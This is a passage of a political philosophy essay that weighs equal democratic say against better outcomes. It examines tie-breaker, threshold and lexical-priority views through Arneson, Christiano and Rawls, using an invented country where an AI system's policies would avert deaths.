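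The test compares the available systems, so the best one need not be good. Arneson says that to defend an undemocratic regime for Canada, one would only have to show that its results, however miserable, would be "a bit better" than those of any other available system.

He nevertheless favours democracy on instrumental grounds, and he does not claim that any attractive alternative is feasible now. He also denies that competent people have a right to rule. Experts might make better laws and still produce worse results overall, for instance if universal suffrage makes citizens more public-spirited and cooperative. So if an AI system's policies would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, an instrumentalist would still have to weigh that benefit against whatever citizens lost by no longer deciding for themselves.

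The outcomes that count can even include how equally people treat one another. Arneson imagines a leader who holds all political power and uses it to keep everyone else on an equal footing. He compares this with Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where, as he pictures it, a stable Protestant majority could subordinate Catholics by law even though every Catholic could vote. Someone who cares about social equality might therefore have to prefer a nondemocratic regime in some circumstances. This argument is convincing, but it supports weighing one kind of equality against another, and someone who does that may still give equal political say substantial weight.

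### Power over others

Arneson's *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) opens with a line from Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play, a judge gives a child to the servant who raised him instead of the mother who left him behind. Arneson takes a similar view of political power. The first three steps below are the core of his argument, as set out in *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a teaching handout on his paper. The last two extend it to the tie-breaker view.

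1. A right to an equal say gives people significant power over the lives of others.
2. Only its results can justify a right to significant power over the lives of others.
3. So only its results can justify a right to an equal say.
4. If another arrangement would bring the people subject to it a real gain, nobody's claim to an equal say can stand in the way.
5. If the results are the same, keeping an equal say costs nobody anything, so it may decide the matter.

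A democrat could object to the opening premise, because one vote among 50 million hardly gives anyone significant power. But if a vote gives so little power, it is hard to see why losing it matters much, unless the loss matters because of the standing that goes with a vote.

Defenders of equal say mostly reject the claim that only results can justify power over others. Kolodny and Estlund object to such power largely because it is asymmetric, and equal votes remove the asymmetry whatever the voters decide. A supporter of Singer's compromise would add that a fair procedure for settling a dispute gives the parties a reason to accept the result, even if another procedure would have produced a better one.

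The claim is also ambiguous. It may mean that power over people must serve those people, which is plausible. But an equal say might be one way of serving them. Li (2022) argues that people's interest in being equal authors of their polity is part of what equal citizenship means. If he is right, taking away their say harms them, and a small gain elsewhere may not make up for it. The claim may instead mean that only results independent of democratic standards can justify power. That would exclude the interest Li describes, but it is close to what Arneson set out to prove.

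According to the handout, Arneson replies that people are not equal in the relevant ways. They differ greatly in political skill and in how motivated they are to work out what justice requires, so only instrumental reasons, such as preventing abuse by corrupt elites, could support giving everyone an equal say. This doesn't seem to answer Li, because people can differ in political skill and still each have an interest in not ranking below the others.

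In *Democracy and Equality* (2007), Steven Wall argues against defences of democracy that rest on equality. He claims that the ideal of political equality, on its most plausible readings, has no justificatory force of its own. Wall (2022), in *Natural Aristocracy, Instrumentalism, Equality and Excellence*, adds that one can believe people differ in their ability to govern without denying that they have equal moral worth. A teacher's greater say in the classroom is appropriate to the relationship between teacher and students, whereas a racial caste hierarchy is not appropriate to any relationship. Defenders of equality usually accept the teacher's authority, so they must explain why political authority is different. They can reply that students leave the classroom while citizens mostly cannot leave the state, but this shows only that political hierarchy is harder to escape.

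Wall also raises a problem for the tie-breaker view, though he does not discuss it by name. He imagines a ship with two sailors who would steer it equally well, one through skill and the other through luck. An instrumentalist would be indifferent between them. On the view Wall calls natural aristocracy, the skilled sailor has the better claim, because it is fitting for those who can do a task well to do it. So when results are equal, competence might break the tie instead of equality. A coin flip might too, since Arneson denies that voting is intrinsically fair but allows that flipping a coin sometimes is. Anyone who wants equal say to break the tie needs a positive argument for it, and the usual arguments, if they work at all, seem to support giving it more weight than a tie-breaker has.

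### The mountain and the beach

Arneson also argues from cases, including one in which five strangers are in danger high on a mountain so steep that they must rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers and two know nothing about mountains. The two propose that everyone vote on the route, because the choice affects everyone equally. The three refuse and, being stronger, impose their own decisions. Arneson sides with the three, since he thinks nobody has a right to join in a decision if her participation makes the decision worse and does serious, avoidable harm to others.

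The stakes on the mountain may be so high that we fail to notice a weak right to a say. Arneson replies that the stakes in politics are very high too, so even "a small pro tanto consideration" against imposed hierarchy would be outweighed when a society chooses its form of government. This is the closest he comes to the tie-breaker view. But the consideration has to be weighed against the difference in results between two forms of government, which may be small even when a great deal is at stake. A country's policies affect millions of lives, but the results of government by its voters and by an AI system might differ by only 50 deaths a year. On the mountain, the difference is nearly as large as the stakes, because a bad route could kill all five people.

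He then lowers the stakes, so that a mistake means broken bones or an extra night of agony in the cold, and still sees no right to a say. But broken bones are a serious harm to accept for the sake of a vote on the route. A better test would be a case where the mountaineers' route only gets everyone down ten minutes sooner. On the tie-breaker view, the three should still impose it. This seems wrong partly because they would be using force, but even if they simply ignored the other two, those two would have a complaint, because saving ten minutes does not justify ignoring them.

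Someone might also tolerate being bossed about in an emergency but not for life. Arneson therefore imagines a mountain so tall that the party spends years descending and never reaches the bottom. He thinks the longer descent does not weaken the case for rule by the competent, and he attributes any remaining discomfort to the close contact among five people, which citizens of a large state do not have. He says that legislators who pass bills he dislikes do not make him feel bullied, mainly because he never meets them. But people who spent their lives on a mountain would have to decide many things besides the route, such as how to share the food, and skill at climbing does not make someone better at deciding those.

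In Arneson's other case, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few sunbathers with lifeguard training can organise a rescue that saves everyone at reasonable risk. He argues that the others' duty to help includes a duty to obey the lifeguards. Similarly, if only a nondemocratic government could function well in some circumstances, which he calls a "big if", people would have a duty to cooperate with it. But everyone on the beach knows what a successful rescue would be, so any disagreement there is thin in Valentini's sense. Even she would therefore let the lifeguards decide, and the case is a poor guide to disagreements about justice itself.

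### Courts, central banks and agencies

Most democrats accept institutions that depart from equal say. Judges strike down laws, central bankers set interest rates, and expert agencies decide which medicines may go on sale. Borgebund and Matravers (2024), in *Judicial review, plural weighted voting, and democracy*, examine the argument that judicial review is no better than giving some citizens extra votes, because both breach political equality for the sake of better outcomes. They read it as a reductio, which implies that anyone who finds plural voting unacceptable must reject judicial review too. Someone who holds the tie-breaker view can instead accept judicial review and conclude that plural voting would also be acceptable if it improved results.

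The intrinsic case for elections may not be much stronger. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that equality gives no significant reason to insist on electoral regimes, partly because elected officials make decisions independently of the people who elected them. It defends representative democracy on instrumental grounds.

All this shows that people give up some equal say for better results, which a pluralist also expects. It would favour the tie-breaker view only if they did so for tiny improvements, and supporters of central banks and constitutional courts usually claim large ones, such as avoiding high inflation or protecting minorities. Central banks also take little away from equal say. A legislature can normally change a central bank's mandate, and citizens remain equal to one another when none of them votes on interest rates. Constitutional courts are better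 evidence for the tie-breaker view, since voters may wait decades to reverse a ruling where the constitution is hard to amend. But most people who accept that loss of equal say think the court protects something important.

### Taking the vote from a group

Suppose the country of 50 million takes the vote from the 2 million citizens who do worst on a test of political knowledge, and policy improves enough to prevent 50 deaths a year. The tie-breaker view implies that the country should do this if the difference is noticeable, but most democrats would think it wrong.

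Instrumentalists may doubt that disenfranchising people would improve policy. Politicians can neglect people who have no vote, and whoever writes a voting test can use it to exclude opponents, as officials in the American South did with literacy tests for Black citizens. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* defends democratic institutions as the least likely to be controlled by one group for its own benefit. An instrumentalist can use this argument to support a firm rule against disenfranchisement, even where an exception looks beneficial.

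To remove these worries, suppose that nobody could abuse the test and that all 50 people saved each year belonged to the group without a vote. The law would still declare 2 million people unfit to take part in governing their country. An instrumentalist can count their humiliation as a bad result. The life-years saved come to about six and a half hours a year for each member of the group. If the humiliation is worse for each of them than losing that much life, the instrumentalist should oppose the law too. But the law also seems to wrong people who don't mind the insult because they have come to believe they are inferior, and that is harder to explain in terms of results.

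A lottery helps to separate the insult from the loss of a say. If the country excluded 2 million citizens at random from each election, just as many people would lose their vote, but nobody would be ranked as inferior. If this prevented 50 deaths a year, it would seem much less objectionable, and perhaps not wrong at all. Much of the judgment against disenfranchisement is therefore about ranking people. That judgment counts against applying the tie-breaker view to competence tests or plural voting, but it is less relevant to rule by an AI system that leaves every citizen without a vote. One could consistently hold that ranking citizens is seriously wrong and that, when all of them would lose their say together, the choice should depend on outcomes.

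### The three gaps

How the tie-breaker view applies to the invented country depends on what counts as a tie.

| Deaths the alternative would avert each year | Pure instrumentalism | Equal say breaks exact ties only | Equal say also breaks near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | Keep democracy | Keep democracy |
| 50 | Move | Move | Keep democracy, if 50 deaths are too few to notice |
| 5,000 | Move | Move | Move |
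| 100,000 | Move | Move | Move |

If equal say breaks only exact ties, the country should give up democracy to prevent a single death a year. Averaged over all citizens, one death is a loss of about 19 seconds of life per person, so a year of equal say would have to be worth less than that. Exact ties hardly ever occur, so in practice this version is the same as pure instrumentalism.

The view is more plausible if it allows for near-ties, but it then depends heavily on what counts as a "noticeable" difference. About 625,000 people die in this country each year, and chance alone would move that number by hundreds. Fifty extra deaths would not show up in national statistics, whereas 5,000 would raise the total by 0.8 per cent. But a loss that is hard to detect can still matter, as those 50 deaths would to the families. Near-ties also add up. If decisions by voters led to 50 more deaths a year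 than the alternative in each of 100 policy areas, each area alone would be a near-tie, but the total would be 5,000 extra deaths a year. On this view, whether the country should keep democracy would then depend on whether it considered the areas separately or together.

Critics of instrumentalism regard these results as collapse. Kapelner, in a 2021 doctoral thesis, says that non-instrumentalists do not rule out ever replacing democracy, but they deny that it is an optional piece of institutional design, like the number of judges on a supreme court. People who struggle for democracy complain that something essential is missing from their political lives. Brennan, by contrast, compares democracy to a hammer, which we should replace if we find a better one. Kapelner notes that instrumentalists can reply that a better system is very unlikely to come along. That reply doesn't help here, because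 the question is what to do if an AI system did govern better.

Instrumentalists can accept the results in the table and deny that they are a problem. If equal say has no value in itself, it should never change a decision, and calling this a collapse assumes that equal say has the very weight in dispute. Ziliotti quotes the political scientist Jack Knight, who doubts that arguments about consequences will persuade people who value equality most, or that arguments about equality will persuade people who value consequences most. The tie-breaker view is harder to defend than pure instrumentalism, because its supporters have already granted that equal say matters in itself and have to explain why it matters so little. They can't explain this with the premise that power over others must be justified by its results, because that premise would leave equal say with no intrinsic value.

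## Thresholds beyond which democratic decisions lose their authority

On the tie-breaker view, almost any difference in results overrides an equal say. On the threshold view, democratic decisions bind citizens, including those who voted against them, until the results become bad enough. Many people seem to think this way. They would pay a tax they thought foolish, since the legislature had passed it, but they would refuse to help enforce a law that took the vote from Catholics, and neither choice would feel like a calculation.

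### How a threshold differs from a weight

Weighing also produces a cut-off. If a year of equal say is worth nine hours of life to each citizen, then in the invented country of 50 million, democracy and its best alternative are equally good overall when the alternative would avert 1,667 deaths a year. At 1,600 deaths there is only slightly more reason to keep democracy than to replace it, and at 1,700 only slightly less. If democratic decisions instead have authority up to a threshold of 10,000 avoidable deaths a year, citizens have a full duty to obey at 9,900 deaths and none at 10,100.

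This threshold is six times as high as the point where the weights balance, so citizens would sometimes have to accept losses greater than the value of their say. Joseph Raz's idea of a protected reason may explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a protected reason as one that favours an action and also strips some opposing reasons of their usual force. Court rulings seem to work this way. The losing party has to pay damages even if the money would do more good in her hands, because courts exist partly to end such arguments. If votes work the same way, a citizen who expects a new law to cause 2,000 deaths a year may campaign against it but has to obey it in the meantime. The threshold is the point at which the harm becomes too great for a vote to exclude it as a reason to disobey.

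Harm can defeat a duty by outweighing it or by undercutting it. In an example from Brettschneider's *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority* (2011), someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee stops on the way to help at an accident. The need to help outweighs her promise, but the promise still counts for something, so she should apologise or meet the friend later. If the friend had extracted the promise at gunpoint, she would owe nothing, because the threat undercuts the promise.

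The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this distinction to democracy. Limits undercut democracy's authority when they come from its own foundations, but can only outweigh that authority when they come from other values. For example, a citizen may have a duty to her compatriots to respect their vote for an unjust war, and a stronger duty to the people under attack not to take part.

### Christiano's limits

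Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, derives the limits of democracy from public equality, the same value that gives democracy its authority. Public equality requires that citizens can see that they count as equals. He thinks they can see this in an equal say, in liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and expression, and in a guaranteed economic minimum. A longer list would include things whose connection with equality is controversial.

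When an assembly decides by equal votes, its procedure realises public equality, whatever the outcome. A citizen who then refuses to pay a tax she considers unjust is claiming a greater say than others have. But if the assembly knowingly takes the vote or the freedom to worship from some citizens, everyone can see that the law treats them as inferiors, so passing it no longer expresses the equality of all. Because the law's authority depended on expressing that equality, citizens have no duty to obey it. They may still have practical reasons to comply, such as avoiding disorder, and they still have to obey the assembly's other laws.

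Two further limits fit this account less well. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, notes that no particular law is to blame when a country fails to provide an economic minimum, so Christiano treats the failure as weakening the assembly's authority in general. The other limit concerns persistent minorities, such as some indigenous peoples, who share so few interests with the majority that they are almost always outvoted. Each member has an equal vote, but Christiano thinks that the group has no real means of affecting the law and that this violates public equality.

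### Can a value be intrinsic and conditional?

Brettschneider agrees that courts may strike down laws that violate basic rights, but he thinks such laws keep some authority because a democratic assembly passed them, so he thinks people who rightly break an unjust law should accept their punishment. He asks whether Christiano's all-or-nothing view turns into instrumentalism. If a democratic decision loses all its authority when its results are bad enough, its authority seems to have depended on results.

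Christiano replies that a value can be intrinsic without being unconditional, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Many people think pleasure is good in itself but see no value in a sadist's pleasure. Similarly, keeping a promise may be valuable in itself except when the promise was to do something seriously immoral. Christiano does not commit himself to these accounts of pleasure and promising, and uses them only to show that conditional intrinsic value makes sense.

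The reply succeeds. Instrumentalists have a reason to give up democracy whenever another system would produce better results. Christiano holds that even a major injustice leaves democratic authority intact unless it amounts to public inequality. He agrees with Brettschneider that something is lost when a court has to protect people's rights, but they disagree about whether the law that violates those rights has any force of its own.

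A good example supports Christiano. Suppose a legislature bars one citizen, who has done nothing wrong, from voting in the next election or two. A court should surely strike this law down. But if every democratic decision carries weight, it is hard to see how one person's vote in two elections could outweigh a decision by a whole country's legislature. On the invented figures, if the legislature passes 500 laws a year and each accounts for an equal share of the 50,000 life-years that equal say is worth annually, citizens' say over this law is worth 100 life-years. Even if the excluded citizen loses her say for eight years, that loss amounts to only about three days of life.

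Brettschneider could answer that singling someone out wrongs her far more than the loss of a vote, and that the majority has no serious interest in excluding her. Both points seem right. But the wrong would have to be worse than losing a hundred years of life, and worse still in a larger country. A court's power to protect her should not depend on the size of the population.

Balancing does better when people reasonably disagree about whether a policy violates a right. If citizens dispute whether an economic policy leaves some of them below the minimum, Brettschneider would have courts defer to the legislature. He thinks Christiano would have to let courts intervene whenever the policy actually does. Christiano can mostly avoid this implication because his limits concern publicly clear violations. But he then has to accept that a policy can leave people in poverty and still bind them, as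 long as the failure is hard to prove.

### Four kinds of threshold

Christiano's main threshold is a violation of rights. A threshold could also be an absolute floor, below which results are unacceptable whatever the alternatives; a gap between democracy's results and those of the best alternative; or a cumulative loss, which grows for as long as the gap lasts. John Halstead claims that real democracies already make errors bad enough to cross some thresholds. The table applies one example of each kind to the invented country, where people live for 80 years on average. The figures for the last three thresholds are also invented.

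| Threshold | 50 avoidable deaths a year | 5,000 a year | 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights: a law clearly violates core rights | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Floor: life expectancy falls below 70 | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Gap: more than 10,000 avoidable deaths a year | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Cumulative loss: 100,000 avoidable deaths in total | Crossed after 2,000 years | Crossed after 20 years | Crossed after 1 year |

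Suppose the country has free elections, liberal rights and a decent economic minimum, and that its voters reject some of an AI system's recommendations on road safety and vaccination. As a result, 5,000 more people die each year, with the risk falling evenly on everyone. No law treats anybody as an inferior, so the voters have not crossed the rights threshold. The economic minimum depends on how well people live, not on how much better they could live, so a country whose citizens live to 80 stays above it however good the AI system's advice becomes. Christiano's internal limits on democratic authority therefore seem not to apply here, even at 100,000 deaths a year.

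Christiano adds a "minimum outcome standard" for persistent minorities, under which a group is treated unjustly if its interests fall below some level. If most of the 5,000 deaths were in a minority that kept losing votes on clinics in its region, he could say that the assembly had lost its authority. Ten asks why only persistent minorities should have this protection, since migrants may be treated worse, as may criminals who receive excessive sentences because voters believe myths about crime. He suggests that if every available democratic procedure kept producing very unjust results, a society would have good reason to delay introducing democracy.

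Christiano answers that the alternatives matter too. He argues that a democracy may repeatedly violate public equality and still be the best protection available, because giving power to an even smaller group is an unreliable way to protect a minority from the majority. He thinks the evidence supports this, and that democracy loses its authority altogether only if violations of basic rights are severe, widespread and unavoidable. So falling below a floor shows that a democracy has fallen short, but does not by itself show that it should be replaced.

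Letting 100,000 people die each year may also violate their right to life, but a threshold based on that right seems to depend on the available alternatives. Previous generations could not have prevented most of those deaths, and few people think their governments violated anyone's rights by failing to. If the violation begins only when an AI system finds a better policy, the threshold is a gap between the results of the democratic decision and those of the best alternative.

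Better evidence might also weaken the case for democracy. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, says that democracy has intrinsic value because, for many decisions, citizens have no publicly shared standard of good outcomes. An AI system might predict the effects of a vaccination scheme so reliably that everyone could see it would prevent 5,000 deaths at little cost. That would remove some of the disagreement that gives citizens a reason to settle the matter by vote. But people could see the benefit without seeing that they were being treated as equals. Christiano denies that an autocrat who produced just outcomes would realise public equality, since the people left out of the decisions would have good reason to think that their interests counted for less.

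Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, doubts that people denied an equal say would always have good reason to think their interests matter less. A country could openly give some people extra votes for their better judgment without suggesting that other people's interests matter less. His point seems stronger when an AI system decides and no citizen gets extra votes, though citizens might still suspect whoever built it.

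Christiano allows that values unrelated to equality can count against a democratic decision, so he is not committed to keeping democracy however bad its outcomes. On his view, 5,000 deaths a year might outweigh a decision's authority without removing it. But his account of the limits of that authority does not settle how many deaths this would take, because that is a question of weight.

### Adding up the years

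A yearly gap of 5,000 deaths adds up to 100,000 after 20 years. By then each citizen has faced a total risk of death of about 1 in 500, the same as if all 100,000 deaths had occurred in one year. If 100,000 deaths in one year would end democracy's authority, it seems arbitrary to disregard the same number spread over 20 years.

But adding up past deaths comes too late, because a change of government will not bring those people back. The change would prevent 5,000 deaths in year 21, as many as in year 1. If that was not enough to justify it in year 1, it is hard to see why it should be enough in year 21.

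The country could instead add up the deaths it expects in the future. If it looks 20 years ahead, a steady gap of 5,000 deaths a year crosses the threshold immediately, which is the same as setting a gap threshold of 5,000 deaths a year. If it looks ahead indefinitely, even 50 deaths a year will eventually add up to more than the threshold.

The cumulative death total also leaves out what citizens gain from self-government over the same period. Suppose democracy leads to 1,000 more deaths a year than the alternative, a loss of 30,000 life-years, and equal say is worth 50,000 life-years a year. Democracy is then better every year, even though the extra deaths reach 100,000 after a century. A supporter of the cumulative threshold would have to explain why deaths add up over time but the value of self-government does not, perhaps by arguing that self-government is a status whose value counts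 only once.

A long record should make citizens more confident about the size of the gap, but it doesn't change the threshold. After one year, voters might reasonably suspect that the AI system had been lucky or that its designers had overstated its results, but that is much less plausible after 20 years of good advice.

Some people will deny that scattered deaths can add up to a catastrophe. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* replies to Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who argued that the state may have to execute murderers if executions deter enough murders. It argues that someone can believe a catastrophe would justify a normally forbidden act and still reject capital punishment, even if executions deter many murders. But executions deliberately kill people, whereas making an AI system's road-safety rules binding does not. Even if scattered deaths cannot justify killing,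 they may still justify taking away a vote on speed limits.

### Why here and not somewhere else?

Thresholds are familiar from the wider ethical debate about deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results than the alternatives. This view is hard to defend when refusing to do such an act would allow a disaster. In 1989 the legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a "threshold deontologist". As Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thinks it wrong to torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but permissible, and perhaps required, if doing so would save enough people.

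The main objection is that any particular number is arbitrary. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* states the problem as four claims that cannot all be true: there is a number at which the wrong act becomes right, nobody can specify that number without being arbitrary, the number marks the difference between right and wrong, and that difference cannot be arbitrary. The same problem arises if the wrong act is defying a democratic decision rather than torturing someone, since it is unclear why the line should be 10,000 deaths and not 9,000.

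Christiano's rights threshold largely escapes the objection. According to Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Alexander's basic worry is that thresholds are alien additions, which a theory adopts only to avoid counterexamples. Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality, so a rule against violating public equality is not an alien addition to his theory. The theory must still draw some lines, such as the level of the economic minimum, but it explains why there should be lines and roughly where they go. A threshold of 10,000 deaths does not come from the value of democracy itself, so the objection applies to it in full. Unfortunately, this is the kind of threshold one would need if AI advice came to do much better than voters.

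Many people reply that the line is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald. In the same way, 50 deaths a year may clearly be too few to cross the line and a million clearly enough. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* objects that a vague boundary also needs a reason for being where it is. The boundary between red and orange is vague, but people agree on roughly where it lies, and for colours that agreement settles the matter. In ethics, a whole society can agree and be wrong. That is true, but agreement can still be evidence. If nearly everyone who had thought carefully about democracy put the line between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths a year, that would be some reason to think it lay there.

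*Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends a different reply, that vague moral terms have sharp boundaries nobody can know. The four claims would then be consistent, since there could be a correct number that we had no way of finding. But it seems odd that we could know everything about the deaths and the votes and still be missing the fact that made 10,000 the right number rather than 9,000. Such a number would also be of little use to a citizen deciding whether to obey.

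Another option is a sliding threshold, which rises with the seriousness of the wrong. It takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. For democracy, the threshold could be low if an AI system took over only road safety and very high if it took over the whole government. A sliding threshold is much more plausible than a single number, but it is hard to distinguish from weighing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the sliding version can perhaps be shown to give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongs. In the invented country, a rule that the gap must be at least six times the value of equal say gives the same verdicts as valuing each citizen's say at about 53 hours a year instead of nine.

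### Close to the line

A fixed threshold also lets a tiny change in results produce a large change in duty. At 9,999 deaths a year everyone has to obey, but at 10,001 nobody does. Some philosophers accept such abrupt changes. Robert Nozick compared the moral transition to the sudden shifts studied in catastrophe theory, the mathematics of discontinuous change. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, which concerns what it takes for a being to matter morally, defends thresholds that mark moderate shifts in moral status instead of radical ones. Its approach could be adapted here, so that crossing the line weakened the duty to obey without abolishing it. Andersson and Werkmäster (2026), in *Resilience and Sorites in the Normative Domain and Beyond*, argue that a sharp cut-off may result from a gradual decline in resilience, which is roughly how well a judgment survives small changes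 in the case. A duty might then become steadily easier to defeat before it gave way, which would make the last step less surprising.

Alexander raises a stranger problem. Suppose torturing one person would be permissible to save 1,000 people, but only 999 are in danger. It may then be permissible to endanger one more person, because this makes the torture permissible and the torture saves all 1,000. Similarly, if a law stops binding a minister once it causes 10,000 deaths a year, she could take a law that causes 9,999, make it slightly more dangerous, declare that it no longer binds her, and save everyone. A rule against relying on harm one has caused would prevent this, but it is another addition that needs its own justification.

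In politics, the incentives a threshold creates are more worrying than this puzzle. Anyone who would gain power when the threshold is crossed has a reason to let results get worse, or to exaggerate how bad they are. The company that runs the AI system could phrase good advice so that voters reject it. A government close to the threshold would be tempted to hide deaths, though it would also have a strong reason to prevent them. Weighing outcomes against democracy's value, instead of setting a threshold, doesn't avoid the problem, because power would still be transferred abruptly even if the moral balance shifted gradually. The remedy is probably to transfer power in small steps, one policy area at a time, and to keep anyone who would benefit from a transfer out of the measurement of results.

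### Who says that the line is crossed?

If each citizen may judge for herself whether a democratic decision has crossed the threshold, democratic authority will fail where it is most useful. Christiano discusses opponents of stem cell research who believe that a fertilised egg is a person, and therefore that the law allows researchers to kill large numbers of people. Supporters of the research believe that a ban would leave patients to suffer for no good reason. If enough deaths cancelled the duty to obey, either side could say that the law had lost its authority whenever it lost the vote, yet voting is supposed to settle this kind of dispute.

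Christiano's requirement that violations be publicly clear suggests a solution. Only deaths that practically everyone counts as deaths, and that practically everyone can see the policy would prevent, should count towards the threshold. This would leave out stem cells and include road accidents. It would also leave out many real harms when people disputed the evidence for them.

Somebody has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Voters may be making the mistakes in question, and an AI system would be judging its own performance. Courts are more independent. Christiano's test for judicial review is whether a court reliably strikes down laws that violate public equality and leaves other laws alone, and he is not sure that American courts pass. A court that had to estimate a gap in outcomes would find this test harder to pass, because it would have to know how many people would have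 died under a policy that nobody tried.

*Deontology and the Arbitrary* proposes to treat moral thresholds like legal ones. A legislature setting a speed limit picks an arbitrary figure from a range that is not arbitrary, because the law has an aim. For democracy, weighing the value of equal say against lives lost can supply the range. If a year of equal say is worth between an hour and a day of life, the threshold should fall between about 190 and 4,600 deaths a year. A constitution might set it at 4,000 and provide that, if independent auditors found a larger gap for three years running, the AI system's recommendations in that area would take effect unless two-thirds of the legislature voted against them. It could also set an expiry date, as many constitutions do for emergency powers.

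A threshold on outcomes seems best used as a rule that citizens adopt in advance. Nobody then has to claim that 4,000 is morally special, and the rule is less open to manipulation than a fresh judgment about each law. But where to set the threshold still depends on how the competing values are weighted, and voters have to agree to adopt it. If they refused to adopt any such rule while thousands of people died each year, someone would have to impose one on them, and whether that was permissible would depend on how much their say was worth.

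## Absolute priority for political equality and the fanaticism objection

With either a weight or a threshold, someone must still say how many avoidable deaths are too many. A democrat can avoid naming a number by ranking equal say above welfare altogether, so that no number of lives saved could justify giving it up. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. John Rawls coined the term, and he gave the basic liberties, including the right to vote, this kind of priority over other social goods.

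### What Rawls ranks above what

Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, states two principles of justice. The first, the liberty principle, gives everyone an equal right to an adequate set of basic liberties: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that belong to the rule of law. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. The liberty principle always takes priority over the second. Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, gives the example of preaching the ascetic teachings of Jesus. If many people took up these teachings, trade might shrink and leave less to share with the poor, but the state still may not punish anyone for preaching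 them, however much the poor would gain.

Rawls applies the same rule to the vote. A country may not take political liberties from a group on the grounds that its members would block policies needed for economic growth. The rule holds even if the people who lose a liberty are the ones who benefit from losing it, as in the invented country of 50 million when the risks fall evenly. If an AI system replaced democratic choice there and averted 100,000 deaths a year, each citizen would gain an average of 22 months of life over 30 years, and Rawls's rule would still forbid the change.

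Rawls holds that a basic liberty can be limited only for the sake of liberty. The basic liberties conflict with one another, so none of them is absolute, and Rawls distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. A chairman who decides who speaks next regulates free speech, while a ban on defending some religious doctrine restricts it. Regulation is acceptable if it protects what Rawls calls the central range of each liberty, the part people need to develop and use two "moral powers": a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a worthwhile life.

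This leaves room for some delegation. If citizens let an AI system set speed limits but still elected a legislature with power over everything else, they would probably keep the central range of their political liberties, as they do when a central bank sets interest rates. But a hundred transfers of that size could leave the legislature with little to decide, and it would be hard to say which transfer had turned regulation of those liberties into restriction.

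The priority holds only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society could establish the basic liberties and let people exercise them fully if it had the political will. Rawls says this depends on a society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its wealth, which need not be especially high. Taylor distinguishes three readings of how much wealth is needed: enough to run courts and police, enough for citizens to have the schooling and leisure to form plans of life, or enough to help them carry out those plans with things like start-up funds and artistic grants. He defends the second. On all three, the condition depends on what a society can afford, so it is still met when something better than democracy becomes available. Very poor countries are exempt from the priority of liberty, but a country where people live for 80 years and could live longer under an AI system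 is not.

### Hart's objections

In 1973 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised Rawls's original promise of the "most extensive" system of equal basic liberties, objecting that extent cannot settle conflicts between liberties. Rules of debate, for example, limit when people can speak but give them a better chance of being heard. The resulting liberty may be more valuable, but it is not obviously more extensive. Rawls responded by changing the phrase to "a fully adequate scheme" and using the two moral powers to judge what is adequate.

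Hart's other objection bears more directly on the vote. Rawls justifies his principles by imagining representatives who choose them behind a "veil of ignorance". Because they don't know whom they represent, they care a great deal about how badly things could turn out. Hart compared the worst positions with and without a priority rule. Without one, the worst-off person has lost her political liberties in exchange for wealth, wants them back and cares nothing for the money. With one, the worst-off person is barely prosperous enough for the rule to apply and would gladly give up her political liberties to be richer. It is not clear that a self-interested chooser should fear one position more than the other. Many people would fear an extra 1 in 500 risk of death every year more than losing the vote.

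Hart suspected that Rawls was relying on his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who would never exchange political activity for material comfort. Rawls replies that the priority rests on a conception of citizens as free and equal persons, which he readily calls liberal, and not on rational self-interest alone. This supplies the missing premise, but someone who doesn't share the conception has no reason to accept the priority.

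The representatives in Rawls's argument also choose only from a short list of traditional theories, such as utilitarianism. He says he need not show that they would prefer his principles to every alternative someone might add. One could add a near copy of his theory in which the political liberties give way when restricting them would avert 100,000 deaths a year. His argument doesn't show that the representatives would reject this version.

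### The vote compared with conscience and speech

Rawls thinks some basic liberties are more important than others. He treats self-government as one important value among others, and allows that the role of the political liberties in a large modern society is "perhaps largely instrumental" in protecting the other liberties. He thinks they can still have priority if they are essential for that purpose.

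The rank of the vote then depends on facts about how governments behave. Voters can remove rulers who censor or persecute them, which is a good reason to protect elections. But if an AI government protected speech and conscience as reliably as elections do, this argument would no longer support giving the vote the same rank as those liberties.

Taylor doubts that universal voting is essential even now. Suppose a country chose 10 per cent of its people at random for each election and let only them vote. The voters would on average share everyone else's interests, so politicians would have little reason to attack the liberties of the rest, and the country would save a great deal of time. If civil liberties were just as safe, anyone relying on the instrumental argument would have to accept this system. One might reply that politicians could bribe or intimidate a small electorate more easily,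 but Taylor could add a secret draw, or spend some of the savings on legal help for those without a vote.

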